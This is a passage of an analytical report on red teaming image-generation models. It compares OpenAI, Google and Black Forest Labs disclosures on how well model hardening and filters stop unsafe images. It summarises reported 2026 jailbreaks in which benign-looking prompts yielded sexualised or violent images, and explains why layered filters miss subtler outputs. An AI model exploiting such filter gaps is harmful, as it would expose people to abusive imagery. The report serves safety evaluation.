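In thinking mode, the model produced unsafe images less than a third as often as in standard mode, because OpenAI had trained it to turn unsafe requests into safe ones. But the filters missed 12.5% of the remaining unsafe images, compared with 3.9% in standard mode, so almost the same share of attempts succeeded. The remaining images were probably less blatant and harder to recognise. Hardening an image model can therefore greatly reduce the model's own failure rate while barely changing the whole system's.

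In standard mode, 27 of the 685 unsafe pictures got past both layers, compared with about 20 expected if the layers made independent mistakes. In thinking mode, 58 of the 464 got past both, compared with about 56 expected. Assuming independence makes a layered system look safer than it is, though only slightly in this case.

OpenAI writes that it improved its safety model "with new training to address the feedback we've collected". This describes hardening, but OpenAI doesn't publish the model's detection rate before and after that training.

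OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* compares two new image models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on the same fixed set of adversarial prompts. Unsafe pictures got through for 1.64% of prompts with Images 2.0, 1.09% with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare. Neither improvement was statistically significant. OpenAI changed both the image models and the safeguards between the releases, so even a significant difference wouldn't show which change had caused it.

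How much the model and the filters each contribute depends on the subject. For hateful content, Sunburst drew a safe picture for 87.7% of the prompts. For sexual content, most of OpenAI's protection came from filters. They blocked 89.1% of the prompts given to Sunburst, and the model drew a safe picture for only 10.4%, the same share as Images 2.0. These percentages are consistent with 193 sexual prompts, of which four got through with Images 2.0 and one with Sunburst.

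The two cards also give different failure rates for Images 2.0, 0.9% and 1.64%, so their figures can't be combined into a before-and-after comparison.

### Google's model cards

Google publishes less about the effects of its red teaming. *Imagen 3* (2024) reports that specialist teams and other staff attacked the model throughout its development, partly so that safeguards could be added before launch. It describes the model's results on safety tests during development as "similar to or better than" those of Imagen 2.

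Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) both state that evaluations and red teaming helped to "improve the model and inform decision-making". They list safeguards such as filtering the training data, reinforcement learning and product-level filters. Neither card connects a safeguard to a red-team finding or gives a rate of unsafe pictures, so readers can't judge from them how effective the red teaming was. Both cards report human ratings of image editing and infographics with margins of error, so Google can publish measurements of this kind.

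### Learning from live attempts

An operator can add a term to a blocklist or retrain a filter without changing the image model, so it is practical to respond to individual discoveries this way. A new image model would also have to go through quality tests. The operator also sees requests from real users and can suspend accounts. OpenAI suspends accounts in some cases when it detects continuing attempts at biological misuse.

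According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its products. If one in a million were unsafe and got past the filters, that would be 4,000 a week, many more than a typical FLIRT run finds. But the operator would have to recognise these images before training on them, and an unsafe image that no layer flags looks like an ordinary success in the logs. Retraining only on flagged requests would therefore mostly teach the filters to catch what they already catch. Offline reviews with slower, stronger models can find some of the missed cases, as can red teamers and reports from outside researchers.

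Outsiders see a picture or a refusal, but not which layer made the decision. A very quick refusal probably came before image generation. If an old prompt stops working, however, an outsider can't tell whether the operator retrained the image model, which might protect against many other prompts, or added one phrase to a blocklist, which might protect against hardly any. Outsiders also can't usually run a new search for prompts on last month's version of the service, so they have no baseline for measuring how well a fix carries over to other prompts.

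News reports from 2026 show that new prompts continued to bypass safeguards. In June, the British security company Mindgard found that a seemingly harmless prompt could make ChatGPT produce sexualised and graphically violent pictures. OpenAI said it had acted on the findings, according to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026). CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* reports that the attack worked despite safeguards added after disclosures in January.

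In October, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) reported another attack that produced nude images with recent models from both companies. These episodes are evidence that the protection is incomplete, but the earlier repairs may still have helped, because a few prompts can succeed even after the success rate has fallen a lot.

### FLUX.2: changing the weights before release

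A developer who releases a model's weights can't rely on filters, which users can remove, and can't recall copies if someone later discovers a weakness. Red-team findings are therefore most useful before release, while the developer can still change the weights.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the best documented case. The company hired Cinder, a red-teaming firm, to test early, intermediate and final versions of its five FLUX.2 models. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts to test for two harms: sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Some attacks used text alone, and others asked the model to alter an uploaded picture.

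People labelled the results and recorded how the model had avoided harmful requests, for example by ignoring the prompt or cropping the picture. Black Forest Labs used these notes to refine its fine-tuning. After several rounds, the models had 77% to 98% fewer vulnerabilities than earlier versions. The released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models.

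This is much stronger evidence than a statement that red teaming informed the safeguards. Black Forest Labs identifies the part of the system that changed, and its use of human labels avoids the classifier errors that affect many research results. But it gives only relative reductions. A 98% reduction could be a fall from 50% to 1% or from 5% to 0.1%. Some versions were also distilled, which makes a model smaller or faster, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole change.

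Black Forest Labs doesn't report whether the final test used new prompts. If Cinder tried the same prompts on every version, and the developers fine-tuned the models on those failures, much of the reduction could be specific to those prompts. Other companies' developers had presumably never seen the prompts, so comparing their models with FLUX.2 could make the difference look larger than it would be under a new attack.

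The tests also didn't measure whether someone could restore the removed abilities by fine-tuning the released models. Black Forest Labs expects this to be harder than with other models, partly because it filtered sexual material out of the original training data. Research on concept erasure gives some reason for caution, since hardened models often retain content that the usual prompts no longer produce.

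Further tests with Cinder suggested that standard moderation could stop nearly all the remaining harmful results. Black Forest Labs supplies filters, and the licences for its most capable open models require users to apply them. The requirement helps with companies that follow the licence, but not with someone who runs the model privately and ignores it.

Black Forest Labs can also learn from its own hosted services when it develops later models. Its *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) lists usage data among its sources and developing safety measures among the purposes of its datasets. Black Forest Labs (2026) says that the training text for FLUX 3 includes de-identified information from users' interactions with those services. Attempts to misuse one model could therefore help to harden the next, but copies of FLUX.2 that people have already downloaded will not change.
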